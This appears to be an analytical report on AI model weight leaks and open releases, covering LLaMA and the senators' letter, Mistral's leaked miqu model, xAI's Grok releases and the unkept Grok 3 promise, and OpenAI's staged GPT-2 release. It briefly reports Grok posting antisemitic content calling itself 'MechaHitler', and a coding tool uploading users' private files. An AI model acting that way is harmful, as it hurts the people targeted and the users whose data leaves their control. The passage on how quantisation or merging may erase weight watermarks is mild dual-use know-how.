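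The senators asked whether Meta had assessed the risk of LLaMA spreading beyond its approved users, how many researchers it had approved, and by what criteria. They asked what it had done since the leak to track the model and limit the damage, including any takedown notices, and whether it had changed its policies. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API or a restricted environment on its own servers. The last two questions were about Meta's use of its users' personal data in AI training and research.

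Their main criticism was that the leak had been predictable. They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely because the weights had so little protection, and that it had apparently failed to carry out any meaningful risk assessment. The evidence from the download system supports their claim that the leak was predictable. They acknowledged that open models help researchers find weaknesses and help smaller firms compete, but thought that, for the time being, developers could control centralised models better.

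The senators' examples of harm were less convincing. They wrote that ChatGPT would refuse to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, whereas LLaMA would write it. But OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, while LLaMA was a base model with no such training. The difference was real for users, but it came from Meta's decision to release a base model and would have been the same for approved researchers. The senators also mentioned automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, which are much less serious than the cybercrime they feared.

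The question about an API was probably the most useful. Hosted access would have kept the weights on Meta's servers, as in the structured access Shevlane proposed. But it would also have ruled out some of the research LLaMA was meant for, since studying a model's internal workings requires the weights, or at least much deeper access than an ordinary API provides.

### Did the leak lead to Llama 2?

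Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter. This time anyone could get the weights, for commercial use as well as research. The standard licence still did not cover companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and Fortune (2023) reports that it also banned using Llama 2 to improve other language models. Meta received more than 150,000 download requests in the first week, according to its *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023). Other developers built on the weights, including the French company Mistral, whose miqu model leaked in 2024.

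Vaughan-Nichols (2023), in the popular article *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model*, presents Llama 2's release as a consequence of the leak, writing that Meta gave up trying to suppress the first model once it was easily available everywhere and embraced the release instead.

Meta's own executives provide the best evidence for a connection. LeCun told Goldman that demand for the leaked model surprised the company's leaders. Developers wrote directly to Zuckerberg, LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, urging them to open-source it, and some said it could create an entire industry. These messages led to weekly calls about whether to open the next model. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the attempt to keep LLaMA private to Swiss cheese. Meta had less reason to restrict the next model after the restrictions on LLaMA had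 failed so publicly.

However, Meta had been moving towards openness before the leak. Its researchers had wanted to open the first LLaMA. LeCun had long argued that open models would attract outside developers and help Meta catch up, and The New York Times reports that Zuckerberg told him "I think you're right" in a conversation about matching OpenAI, weeks before the release. On release day, a week before the leak, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was "committed to this open model of research" (Fortune, 2023). "Open" then meant open to approved researchers, so he was not promising to publish the weights, but he was committing Meta to sharing its models outside the company.

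Some of the demand would also have been visible without the leak. When it announced Llama 2, Meta cited more than 100,000 requests for the first model, made through the official application process. Publicity about the leak may have increased that number, but people who already had the torrent had less reason to apply.

The timing suggests that Meta neither gave in quickly after the leak nor followed a settled plan to release its models openly. It was still sending takedown notices on 20 March. In June it was still unclear whether the next model would be open, although Zuckerberg told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the internal discussion was mainly about how to open it. According to Goldman, some executives worried about legal liability and about how Meta could charge for a product it had given away. Zuckerberg consulted both sides and made the final decision.

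The leak could not have forced Meta to release Llama 2 openly, because Llama 2 was a new model whose weights had not leaked, and Meta could have offered it through an API, as OpenAI did with its models. The leak did let Meta see what happened when developers built real products with openly available weights, after months in which its lawyers and researchers could only speculate. This probably made an open Llama 2 more likely, and perhaps earlier, but saying that the leak "led to" it is too strong. The main accounts come from executives who favoured openness and were speaking in 2024, when Llama had become a success, and they had reason to emphasise popular demand over competition with OpenAI. Meta's return to closed models in 2026 also suggests that its openness depended more on commercial strategy than on any belief that weights were bound to leak.

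## Mistral's miqu, 2024: a leak from a business customer

In January 2024, an employee of a company testing a model from Mistral AI, a Paris startup, posted a compressed copy of it online under the name miqu-1-70b. Mistral had built the model on Llama 2, which Meta had released openly six months before the leak. Mistral said it had given the model to business customers, whereas LLaMA had leaked after being shared with thousands of researchers.

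Mistral was then best known for open-weight models. On 8 December 2023 it released one, Mixtral 8x7B, by posting a link to an 87 GB torrent with no explanation, as Willison recounts in *Mixtral of experts*. Three days later it opened an API. Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023) lists three chat models on the new service. The two cheaper ones were open models that anyone could also download. The best, mistral-medium, was a "prototype model" that customers could use only through the API.

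### How the files appeared

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded the files to Hugging Face, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. An anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan that day. The Hugging Face page did not name the model's developer, but it included instructions to write prompts in Mistral's format. This was a strong clue to who made it, because a chat model works best when the user's request is surrounded by the same markers its developer used in training.

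Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at the bank JPMorgan Chase, asked whether the name "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning a Mistral model stored with fewer bits per weight.

Users also examined the files. In *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, Nexesenex found that miqu had the general design of Llama 2 but a different value for a setting that controls how the model tracks word order. Llama 2 handles about 4,000 tokens at a time, but miqu predicted text better when Nexesenex gave it 6,144 tokens than 4,096, so it could evidently use longer passages. Its stated limit was 32,000 tokens, the same as Mistral Medium's. Someone had clearly trained Llama 2 a good deal further, though this did not prove that Mistral had done it.

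AI News, a daily digest of developers' online discussions, reported at the time that miqu might be a leak or a distillation of Mistral Medium and that nobody had proved either. If it was a distillation, an outsider had trained Llama 2 on Mistral Medium's answers, and Mistral had lost no weights. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked the model deliberately as a publicity stunt, a suspicion that was not absurd given how the company had released Mixtral.

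Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X on 31 January that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Pretraining, the long main stage of training, finished on 27 September 2023, the day Mistral released its first open model, Mistral 7B.

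Mensch did not name the employee or the customer. His account is the only direct evidence of how the leak happened. The admission was somewhat embarrassing for Mistral, which makes it more credible, but he also had a reason to stress that the model was old.

### What the watermark could do

A watermark in a weight file is a pattern that lets the developer recognise its model, or one particular copy of it. The developer might change many of the weights slightly according to a secret key, or train the model to give an odd answer to a secret prompt. If each customer's copy has a different pattern, the developer can check a leaked file for the pattern and find out which customer it came from. Meta had apparently not done this with LLaMA.

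Mensch did not explain how Mistral's watermark worked or whether it differed between customers. He knew within three days that the leaker worked for an early customer, as one would expect if the watermark identified the company. But Mistral may have had so few customers with this model that it could find the source by asking them, or someone may have confessed.

The watermark did not stop anyone from copying or running miqu. It could only help Mistral assign blame afterwards, and it would probably have identified a company rather than a person, unless each employee had a separately marked copy. A watermark might deter a leak if the people with access know about it, but the employee in this case either did not know or was not deterred.

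Quantisation rounds the weights, which may erase a watermark made of very small changes, and further training or merging with another model can weaken what is left. Someone with copies from two customers could also compare them to see where they differ. A watermark that survived all this would help trace later models made from the leaked one, which Anlatan had no good way of doing after the NovelAI theft. But only someone who knows the secret can check for the watermark, and a developer that published the secret to prove its case would show people what to remove.

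### What users lost in the compressed copy

The *miqu-1-70b* listing by miqudev has three versions of the model. Dividing each file's size in bits by the model's 70 billion parameters gives the average number of bits per weight.

| File | Size | Average bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| q5_K_M | 48.8 GB | 5.6 |
| q4_k_m | 41.4 GB | 4.7 |
| q2_K | 25.5 GB | 2.9 |

The averages are higher than the numbers in the file names because of the scaling factors and the parts of the model that the format keeps at higher precision. At 16 bits the model would take up 140 GB, and nobody has published that version. Nexesenex thought that miqudev had probably made the smallest file from a 16-bit original, which would mean that the leaker had a higher-precision copy than any made public.

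The small files suited people who wanted to run miqu at home. Nexesenex's own 4-bit version fitted in 48 GB of graphics memory, the amount on two high-end gaming cards, and lower-quality versions fitted in 24 GB or 16 GB. But most tools for fine-tuning and merging models were built for 16-bit weights in a different file format. Within days, 152334H had converted the largest file to that format as *miqu-1-70b-sf*. Another user had tried earlier but put some of the weights in the wrong order.

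Converting the file to 16 bits could not restore the detail lost in compression. Suppose the compressed file can store only multiples of 0.004 for a certain group of weights. An original weight of 0.0137 then becomes 0.012. The 16-bit file is nearly three times the size of the compressed one, but it still stores 0.012, and nothing in it shows that the weight used to be 0.0137.

As a check, 152334H gave the same request to the converted model and the 5-bit one. Both answers were fluent, and they were identical for the first 22 words but differed after that. The two files contain nearly the same numbers, so the difference probably came from the programs that ran them.

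Users measured the cost of further compression with perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a sample of real text, where lower is better. *miqu 1 70b sf exl2 5.5bpw*, one of a set of smaller copies made from 152334H's file, lists these results:

| Bits per weight | Perplexity | Increase over 5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 4.26 | – |
| 4.0 | 4.31 | 1% |
| 3.0 | 4.65 | 9% |
| 2.25 | 6.08 | 43% |

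The loss from quantization is small down to about 4 bits and grows quickly below that. Going from 16 bits to 5 presumably caused little loss, but only someone with the original weights could measure it.

The user Nexesenex improved on miqudev's 2-bit file, the smallest in the leak, by compressing the 5-bit file again to about the same size, using a record of which weights matter most to decide where to keep precision. The result predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 4.22 against 4.31. But the conversion mainly gave users a version they could train and modify, which for most purposes mattered more than the last few bits of precision.

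### How good miqu was

In January 2024, GPT-4 was still the strongest model on most tests, ten months after OpenAI released it. The excitement about miqu began with a post by the user N8 Programs, quoted in TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak unveils Miqu 70b and Mistral 70b* (2024). The post reported that the 4-bit file of miqu scored 83.5 on the EQ-Bench test, higher than every other model except GPT-4.

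EQ-Bench is a narrower test than that ranking suggests. Paech (2023) designed it to measure emotional understanding. In each of its 60 English questions, the model reads a dialogue and predicts how strongly a character feels various emotions. Paech found that scores across many models correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. This makes EQ-Bench a fair guide to general ability, but a particular model can still do much better on one test than on the other.

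| Test | miqu | Mistral Medium | Mixtral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench | 83.5 | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) | Just below Mistral Medium | 8.6 | 8.3 | – |
| German data-protection exams | 17 of 18 | – | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The MT-Bench ranking for miqu comes from another user's post, quoted by Second State (2024), a company that makes software for running models locally. The same user measured miqu's score on HumanEval, a programming test, at about 61%. On MMLU, 152334H's converted copy scored 75.5% on a public leaderboard and 74.0% in 152334H's own run.

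Small differences in these results mean little. *Is the difference really significant?*, a discussion on Hugging Face, cites an average variation of 2.93% between repeated runs of EQ-Bench, or about 2.4 points at miqu's level. Published scores for miqu ranged from 82.9 to 84.5. In the German exams, miqu answered one fewer question correctly than Mixtral and failed to follow an instruction to answer only "OK". The results are nevertheless fairly consistent in placing miqu close to Mistral Medium and behind GPT-4. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in most of the early tests.

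People could now download a model about as good as the one Mistral was charging for. They had no licence for it, which probably put off businesses more than hobbyists, as with LLaMA.

### Was miqu Mistral Medium?

Mensch confirmed in a post that miqu was Mistral's model but did not say that it was Mistral Medium. Many people took the post as confirmation of both. AI News, for example, reported in a headline that miqu was "confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint".

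A good deal of circumstantial evidence suggests that miqu was closely related to Mistral Medium. The two models had the same context length and similar scores. Mistral had also described Mistral Medium as a prototype, which would fit a model built hurriedly on top of someone else's. Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI #49*, put the chance that miqu was Mistral Medium at 89%.

However, Mensch called miqu an old model and wrote that Mistral had made good progress since. Its pretraining ended 75 days before the API opened, so Mistral had time to train it further or replace it. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter discussed the possibility that miqu was a less capable model trained on the same data as Mistral Medium, which could explain why the two gave similar answers. But if Mistral Medium did not also start from Llama 2, its training data would have differed at least in part.

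The scores can't distinguish between these possibilities, because an earlier checkpoint might score only a point or two lower than the finished model, and compression to 5 bits could lower the score by a similar amount. A better test would have been to give both models the same few thousand prompts, with randomness turned off, and measure how often they produced the same next word. Copies of one model should match almost every time, even after compression. Mistral has since withdrawn Mistral Medium from its API, so outsiders can no longer run this test unless someone kept enough of its old answers.

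Miqu was most likely an early version of Mistral Medium, close enough in ability that the difference hardly mattered to users. The difference does affect how long the closed period is taken to be. If miqu was the model behind the API, its weights became public 48 days after the launch on 11 December 2023.

If it was a forerunner, the closed period began when Mistral first gave it to a customer, on a date Mistral has not published. Pretraining ended on 27 September, so the closed period was at most 123 days, or about four months. It was probably shorter, since Mistral would have needed time to teach the model to follow instructions before customers could use it.

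If the leaked model was Mistral Medium itself, it was closed for seven weeks. If it was only a forerunner, that forerunner was closed for up to four months, and the public still cannot download Mistral Medium, almost three years after its launch in December 2023.

### Mistral's response

Anlatan and Meta had both sent copyright notices after their leaks. Mensch responded to the miqu leak by proposing an edit to the description on its Hugging Face page, with the note "Might consider attribution". The Decoder took this as a joke and saw no sign that Mistral planned to have the files removed. The files were still there ten months later, and 980 users had liked the page.

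One user did ask Hugging Face to take the model down, in a thread called *Ethical issue(s)*. The user argued that hosting it was disrespectful to a company that had given so much away and might make other companies less willing to share. Several people replied that they would upload the files again or were already sharing them by torrent. One urged Hugging Face's staff to ask Mistral before doing anything, because Mistral did not seem to mind.

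Mistral lost little by not seeking a takedown, which would have removed the most convenient copy but left the others, as Meta had found. A takedown would also have annoyed the developers who used Mistral's open models, and Mistral needed their goodwill. If miqu was out of date, Mistral could also expect to have a better model to sell soon. It launched Mistral Large on 26 February, four weeks after the leak.

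Leaving the files up did not give anyone a licence to use them. 152334H attached a home-made licence to the converted copy, despite not owning the weights. It allowed almost any use except merging the copy with other models, and specifically forbade the merging program mergekit. In *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, wolfram used mergekit to build a larger, 120-layer model from three overlapping stretches of miqu's 80 layers. 152334H added the licence in an update, so wolfram may have started before it existed. wolfram argued that weights produced by a machine have no copyright, so nobody could grant or refuse permission. If that were right, Mistral's only legal claim would have been against its customer and the employee. Companies that send copyright notices over leaked weights assume that copyright does apply.

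Mistral never published the 16-bit weights. Nexesenex asked for them in *Miqu / Mistral Medium f16 / bf16 weights*, posted on one of Mistral's Hugging Face pages, as a gift to people whose computers could not run Mistral Large. Mistral AI's documentation page, *Mistral Medium 1.0* (2023), gives a retirement date of 16 June 2025, about 18 months after launch. On that page, Mistral recommends Mistral Medium 3.1 as the replacement and invites anyone who wants the version 1.0 weights to get in touch.

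In the terms used here, that is a gated release. Mistral no longer serves the model, but more companies could still obtain it. Mistral does not seem to have a general policy against publishing the Medium series. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026), that version came out with open weights in April 2026. Mistral has not explained why the much weaker first version is still available only on request. It may be awkward to license because it derives from Llama 2, or demand may be too low to justify the work.

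### Business customers as holders of the weights

Mowshowitz thought the leak was embarrassing for Mistral and a lesson in cybersecurity, since a company that intends to keep its weights private has to protect them. But according to Mensch, nobody broke into Mistral. On that account, Mistral had supplied the model to a customer that failed to control its own staff, so better security at Mistral would not have prevented the leak.

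Some customers have good reasons to run a model on their own machines. Using an API means sending data to another company's servers, which a hospital may not be allowed to do with patients' records and a bank may not want to do. To let these customers run the model themselves, the developer has to give them the weights. Encryption protects the file in storage, but an ordinary computer must decrypt the weights to use them, and an administrator can then usually copy them.

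Mistral kept selling this kind of access after the leak. Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024), the announcement of Mistral Large, offered self-deployment "for the most sensitive use cases with access to our model weights". In May 2025, Mistral launched a business version of its chatbot that customers could also host themselves (Willison, 2025). A more recent page, Mistral AI's *Deployment*, lists only cloud providers and Mistral's own computing service for commercial models, and describes local deployment for open-weight ones. Mistral may have become more cautious, or it may arrange self-hosting privately with large customers.

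Counting only customers understates the risk, because any employee with access to the files can leak them. Suppose, for illustration, that ten companies have the weights and 20 people at each can copy them. At the 1-in-1,000 risk per person assumed for the earlier leaks, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. With 50 such companies it rises to 63%, the same as for Stable Diffusion's 1,000 researchers. Mensch described "a few selected customers" but also wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so it is unclear how many people had access.

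Businesses are probably safer recipients than a large group of researchers, because a developer can write penalties into the contract and refuse to renew it, which gives the customer a reason to limit who can open the files. But the contract binds the company, and the person who leaks the weights may be an employee who has little to lose or, as in this case, is overenthusiastic. The developer also cannot reliably check that a former customer has deleted its copy.

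Outsiders usually can't tell how many such copies exist. To the public, Mistral Medium was a model behind an API, like GPT-4. Judging how well Mistral could monitor or withdraw it also required knowing whether any customers had the weights, and Mistral did not mention any such customers in its API launch announcement.

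## xAI's Grok, 2024 to 2026: old models opened, one promise overdue

xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, has published the weights of two older models in its Grok series. Neither had leaked first, so in both cases the developer ended the closed period and chose the day. Musk has also promised to open a third model, Grok 3, but xAI had apparently still not done so by early December 2026.

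Grok is the chatbot on Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the business now operates as SpaceXSI, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026).

### Grok-1: a base model without the assistant

xAI announced Grok-1 in early November 2023 and offered it to paying users of X. On 11 March 2024 Musk said that xAI would open it, as The Verge's *xAI open sources Grok* recounts, and the weights appeared on 17 March. That makes a closed period of about four and a half months.

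xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes a model with 314 billion parameters and a "mixture of experts" design. Parts of the network come in eight alternative versions, called experts, and the model picks two of them for each token. Only about a quarter of the weights therefore do any work on a given token, which makes the model faster than its size suggests. It does not save memory, because the next token may need different experts and the computer has to keep all eight loaded.

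The download was a 318 GB torrent, and Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, expected the model to need about 320 GB of graphics memory. The file size works out at 8.1 bits per parameter, so xAI had published a quantised copy. At 16 bits the file would have been about 628 GB. Four data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each could hold the weights but would have almost no room for the model's working data, so in practice users needed eight, far more than a hobbyist owns.

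xAI published the base model as it stood at the end of pretraining in October 2023. It did not publish the later version, tuned for conversation, that ran as the chatbot on X, so strictly speaking the assistant people had used remained closed after 17 March.

An auditor could not learn from the base model why Grok had given a certain answer on X, since the answer depended partly on later training. Someone looking for prompts that defeat the chatbot's refusals would also have learned less from it. But a base model has no trained refusals to remove, and it is often the better starting point for people who want to build something of their own.

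Outsiders could in principle have made their own assistant from Grok-1, as the Stanford team did when it built Alpaca from LLaMA, but memory was again the obstacle. Ordinary fine-tuning takes around 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer stores several extra numbers for each weight during training. For Grok-1 that is about 5,000 GB, or 63 of the same GPUs. Methods that train only a small set of added weights would have needed much less memory, but still a good deal more than LLaMA did.

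### How good Grok-1 was

The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, tested the model within about a week. *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* (Asif, Choi and colleagues, 2024) covers only three subjects from MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, because the software that came with the weights was so slow.

| Model | Parameters | High school maths | College maths | Global facts |
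|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 175 billion | 24.4% | 33% | – |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 35.6% | 40% | 48% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 38.5% | 46% | 51% |
| Grok-1 | 314 billion | 39.6% | 41% | 44% |

Guessing would score 25%. Over all 470 questions (270 in the first subject and 100 in each of the others), Mixtral got 201 right, Grok-1 192 and Llama 2 184. Those gaps are too small to rank the three models, and three subjects, two of them mathematics, are a poor sample of a language model's abilities. But Grok-1 was nearly seven times the size of Mixtral and needed correspondingly expensive hardware. If it had been much better, even this small test should have shown some sign of it. Asif and colleagues called the results "underwhelming", which seems fair.

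They also gave Grok-1 the opening words of passages that tend to draw offensive continuations, and had a separate program rate its output for toxicity from 0 to 1. Grok-1 averaged 0.355, close to Mixtral's 0.378 and well above GPT-4's 0.222. The better explanation for the gap with GPT-4 is their own caveat that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to avoid such language, while nobody had yet trained this checkpoint of Grok to do so. They also suggested that Grok-1's toxicity might be intentional, since xAI advertised Grok as having a rebellious streak. But because the checkpoint lacked that training, its score is weak evidence of how the chatbot on X behaves.

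In March 2024, most people who wanted an open model were better off with Mixtral, which had been available since December and ran on much cheaper machines. Grok-1 mainly interested researchers who wanted to study a very large mixture-of-experts model. The release was probably of little use to would-be misusers, for the same reasons it was of little use to most other people. xAI also lost little by releasing it, since competitors did not get the tuning that turned the base model into a product.

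### Why xAI opened it

One likely motive was Musk's dispute with OpenAI, which he co-founded and left in 2018. He first sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, eleven days before he announced the release of Grok-1, and filed a second suit later that year. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that in the second suit he accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying its non-profit mission. His lawyers argued at trial that this mission required OpenAI to open-source its technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Pressing that complaint while keeping every version of Grok closed would have been awkward.

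In court on 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt brought up an old email exchange in which Musk had replied "yup" to the idea that OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced. Savitt then asked whether xAI had made its own advanced versions of Grok open source. Musk replied, "No, but it will" (The Verge, *An "ongoing conversation" around open source*). In closing arguments, another of OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that Musk had launched xAI as a for-profit company, not as a non-profit open-source one (KTVU, *Live updates*). The jury found for OpenAI.

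Reporters also suggested that xAI wanted to attract developers, who might build on Grok and improve it. This is less convincing for Grok-1, because a company that mainly wanted developers would presumably have released the tuned model as well, with software fast enough to use. The dispute with OpenAI explains the timing better, though the evidence for this motive is circumstantial.

By August 2025, when xAI opened its second model, it also faced competition from China. Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, quotes Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, as saying that Chinese open models had pushed American companies to follow. Zhou has an interest in that view, as does the newspaper, which belongs to Alibaba, a leading Chinese AI developer. The timing fits, since OpenAI had published its gpt-oss models earlier that month. Malik (2025), in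 *Elon Musk Open-Sources Old Grok AI Model To Woo Developers*, again says that xAI wanted to attract more developers.

### Grok 2.5 and its two names

On 23 August 2025 Musk announced on X that Grok 2.5, "our best model last year", was now open source. xAI's *Grok 2*, the page that accompanies the files on Hugging Face, calls the model Grok 2, "trained and used at xAI in 2024", and does not mention a version 2.5.

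The names "Grok 2" and "Grok 2.5" probably refer to the same model. *xAI's next-gen Grok model didn't arrive on time, adding to a trend* (2025) reports that in December 2024 Tibor Blaho, who looks for unannounced features in AI companies' websites, spotted the label "Grok 2.5" attached to the identifier grok-2-latest. Grok 2.5 would then be a late update of Grok 2 that xAI mostly kept calling Grok 2, though xAI has not confirmed this. Grok 2 came out in August 2024, about a year before the weights did, but if the published checkpoint is the December update, it was closed for only about eight months.

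This time xAI published a model already tuned for conversation but not the base model, nearly the reverse of its earlier release. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists no published training code or information about the training data.

| | Grok-1 | Grok 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Version published | Base model | Tuned assistant |
| Parameters | 314 billion | 268 billion |
| Download | 318 GB | About 500 GB |
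| Bits per parameter | 8 | 16 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | xAI's own, with conditions |

Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* (2025) says Grok 2.5 has 268 billion parameters, which agrees with the size of the download. At 16 bits each, they take up 536 GB, or 499 GB in the binary units that many computers display. xAI's instructions tell the user to convert the weights to 8 bits when loading them, which reduces them to 268 GB, or 33.5 GB on each of eight GPUs. This is why xAI asks for eight GPUs with more than 40 GB each.

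Even tuned weights are only part of the system that X users interacted with, which also gave the model standing instructions and could look up information for it. Several of Grok's best-known failures occurred in 2025, including antisemitic posts in which it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI responded partly by publishing some of its internal prompts, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate*. By then Grok 3 had replaced Grok 2.5, so a researcher studying those failures would want Grok 3's weights as well as the prompts.

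Neither of xAI's two release pages mentions testing what happens when someone fine-tunes the model for harm. xAI may have run such tests without publishing them.

### What the licence allows

Grok-1 is released under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people use, change and sell the material, and that the developer cannot revoke. Grok 2.5's licence is much narrower. Its current text, xAI (2025), dates from 4 November, ten weeks after xAI released the weights.

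Research and other non-commercial use of Grok 2.5 is free. The licence also allows commercial use as long as the company and its affiliates follow xAI's Acceptable Use Policy, a separate document on xAI's website. Some reports wrongly said the licence ruled out commercial use altogether. Anyone who distributes the model, or a product that includes it, must display the words "Powered by xAI". Users may fine-tune the model but may not use it to create or improve any other general-purpose AI model.

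That last condition covers the model's outputs as well as its weights, so it rules out distillation. A later clause seems to contradict it by stating that the agreement places no restrictions on any use of outputs. A court would have to decide which clause prevails, and a cautious company would not want to risk that lawsuit. The licence also ends if the user joins a lawsuit alleging that the model infringes someone's copyright or patent, unless the other side sued first. A publisher that suspected xAI of training on its books would have to choose between suing and using the model.

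The AI engineer Tim Kellogg described the terms as "custom with some anti-competitive terms". They work against the aim of attracting developers, many of whom want to combine models or train new ones. Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* (2025) contrasts them with Musk's complaint three months earlier that OpenAI had become a closed-source company.

The licence is also revocable, and a user who breaks it must delete every copy. As with LLaMA, these terms probably restrain businesses more than anyone else.

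Few people seem to have wanted the model. A year after the release, its Hugging Face page showed 7,813 downloads in the previous month and seven fine-tuned versions, and none of Hugging Face's partner hosting companies offered it. The licence and the hardware requirements are possible reasons. Beebom gives a third, that Chinese models such as Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 already led the open field in August 2025 and had better licences.

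### Grok 3: promised, then retired

Musk said in the post announcing Grok 2.5 that Grok 3 would become open source "in about 6 months" (Çıtak, 2025, *xAI open sources Grok 2.5 model on Hugging Face*). xAI had launched Grok 3 in February 2025, so on that schedule it would stay closed for about a year, until around 23 February 2026.

Earlier that February, someone asked Musk on X whether Grok 3 would be openly available, and he answered "Yes". He was only repeating the pledge, although TechBriefly wrote that his answer fulfilled it. The promised date passed without a release. He gave his "No, but it will" answer in court two months later.

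On 15 May 2026 xAI withdrew Grok 3 from its API, as it had announced in *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*. Customers could not download the model either. By late July Reddit users were complaining that xAI had missed its deadline for open-sourcing Grok 3, according to Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*.

The latest dated evidence is from 8 September 2026, when *Grok 3 (retired)*, an entry in a directory of AI models, still listed the model's licence as proprietary. The directory mainly tracks APIs and might have overlooked weights on Hugging Face. But the release of a former flagship model by one of the largest American developers would have attracted plenty of news coverage, and there is no sign of any up to 5 December. On that date the promise was 285 days overdue, and Grok 3 had been closed for more than 21 months.

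xAI has opened other things in the meantime, which can give the impression that it kept the promise. In January 2026 it published the algorithm that chooses what people see on X. In July it published the code of Grok Build, its programming tool, a day after users discovered that the tool could upload whole folders of their private files to xAI, as Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, describes. Neither release included the weights of Grok 3.

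xAI does not seem to have explained the delay. It may want to avoid helping competitors if its newer models still share a lot with Grok 3, or the work of preparing a release may simply have lost out to other projects during the merger with SpaceX. Musk's dates are also often optimistic. He had hoped to launch Grok 3 itself by the end of 2024, and it came out some weeks late. A delay of more than nine months on a six-month promise is harder to put down to optimism.

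### Can anyone rely on the policy?

When Musk introduced Grok 3 in February 2025, he said xAI's general rule was to open each version of Grok once the next one was fully out and stable. The dates do not support TechBriefly's account of this as an established pattern that began with Grok-1.

| Model | Closed launch | Next generation launched | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | August 2024 | March 2024 |
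| Grok 2.5 | August or December 2024 | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | July 2025 | Not by December 2026 |

xAI opened Grok-1 five months before Grok 2 existed as a product, so the rule cannot explain that release. Grok 2.5 does fit it, with a wait of six months after Grok 3 appeared. For Grok 3 xAI has clearly met the condition and not followed the rule. Its successor, Grok 4, was not only stable but old enough for xAI to retire it on the same day as Grok 3. By August 2026 xAI was selling Grok 4.6, which scored about level with one of OpenAI's best models on a widely used index, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Under the rule, Grok 4 should be open by now too.

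xAI has clearly followed the rule in only one of three cases, but that is a small record, and Grok 3 may still be released. The rule was also vague from the start. Musk did not define "stable", and xAI now releases so many intermediate versions that it is hard to tell which count as a generation. He also did not say whether the public would get the base model or the assistant, or under what licence, and xAI has made a different choice each time.

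For a regulator, the amount of notice xAI gave is more informative than the rule. Musk announced the opening of Grok-1 six days in advance. He promised in early August 2025 to open Grok 2, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*, and did so within the month. xAI gave notice for Grok 3 more than 15 months ago and has not yet opened it. A regulator who had treated Grok-1 as a hosted service, which xAI could monitor and withdraw, would have had less than a week to reconsider, while one who had prepared for Grok 3 to be opened in February 2026 would still be waiting. It is safer to assume that xAI could open any of its models at short notice, whatever it has or has not announced.

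Users may want the weights and not get them. xAI no longer serves Grok 3 and now sends requests for it to Grok 4.3, at Grok 4.3's prices. A company that built a product on Grok 3 might reasonably have expected to be able to run the model itself once that happened. Because the old name still works, a researcher who reruns an experiment from 2025 may not notice that the results come from a different model.

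## OpenAI from GPT-2 to gpt-oss, 2019 to 2025

xAI's open releases were models it had already sold as a chatbot. In August 2025 OpenAI instead published two new models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and kept the weights of its existing products private. It had opened a withheld language model before, in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months.

### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

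OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in 40 GB of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it would not release this model because of concerns about malicious use. People might use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, or write spam and phishing messages. All of this was already possible with human-written text, but OpenAI feared that a model would make such text much cheaper to produce.

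By later standards GPT-2 was a weak writer. It usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample, and even on familiar subjects such as Brexit it succeeded only about half the time. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI withheld the full model partly with future models in mind, and called the decision an experiment that it was not sure was right. It expected that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what developers should publish.

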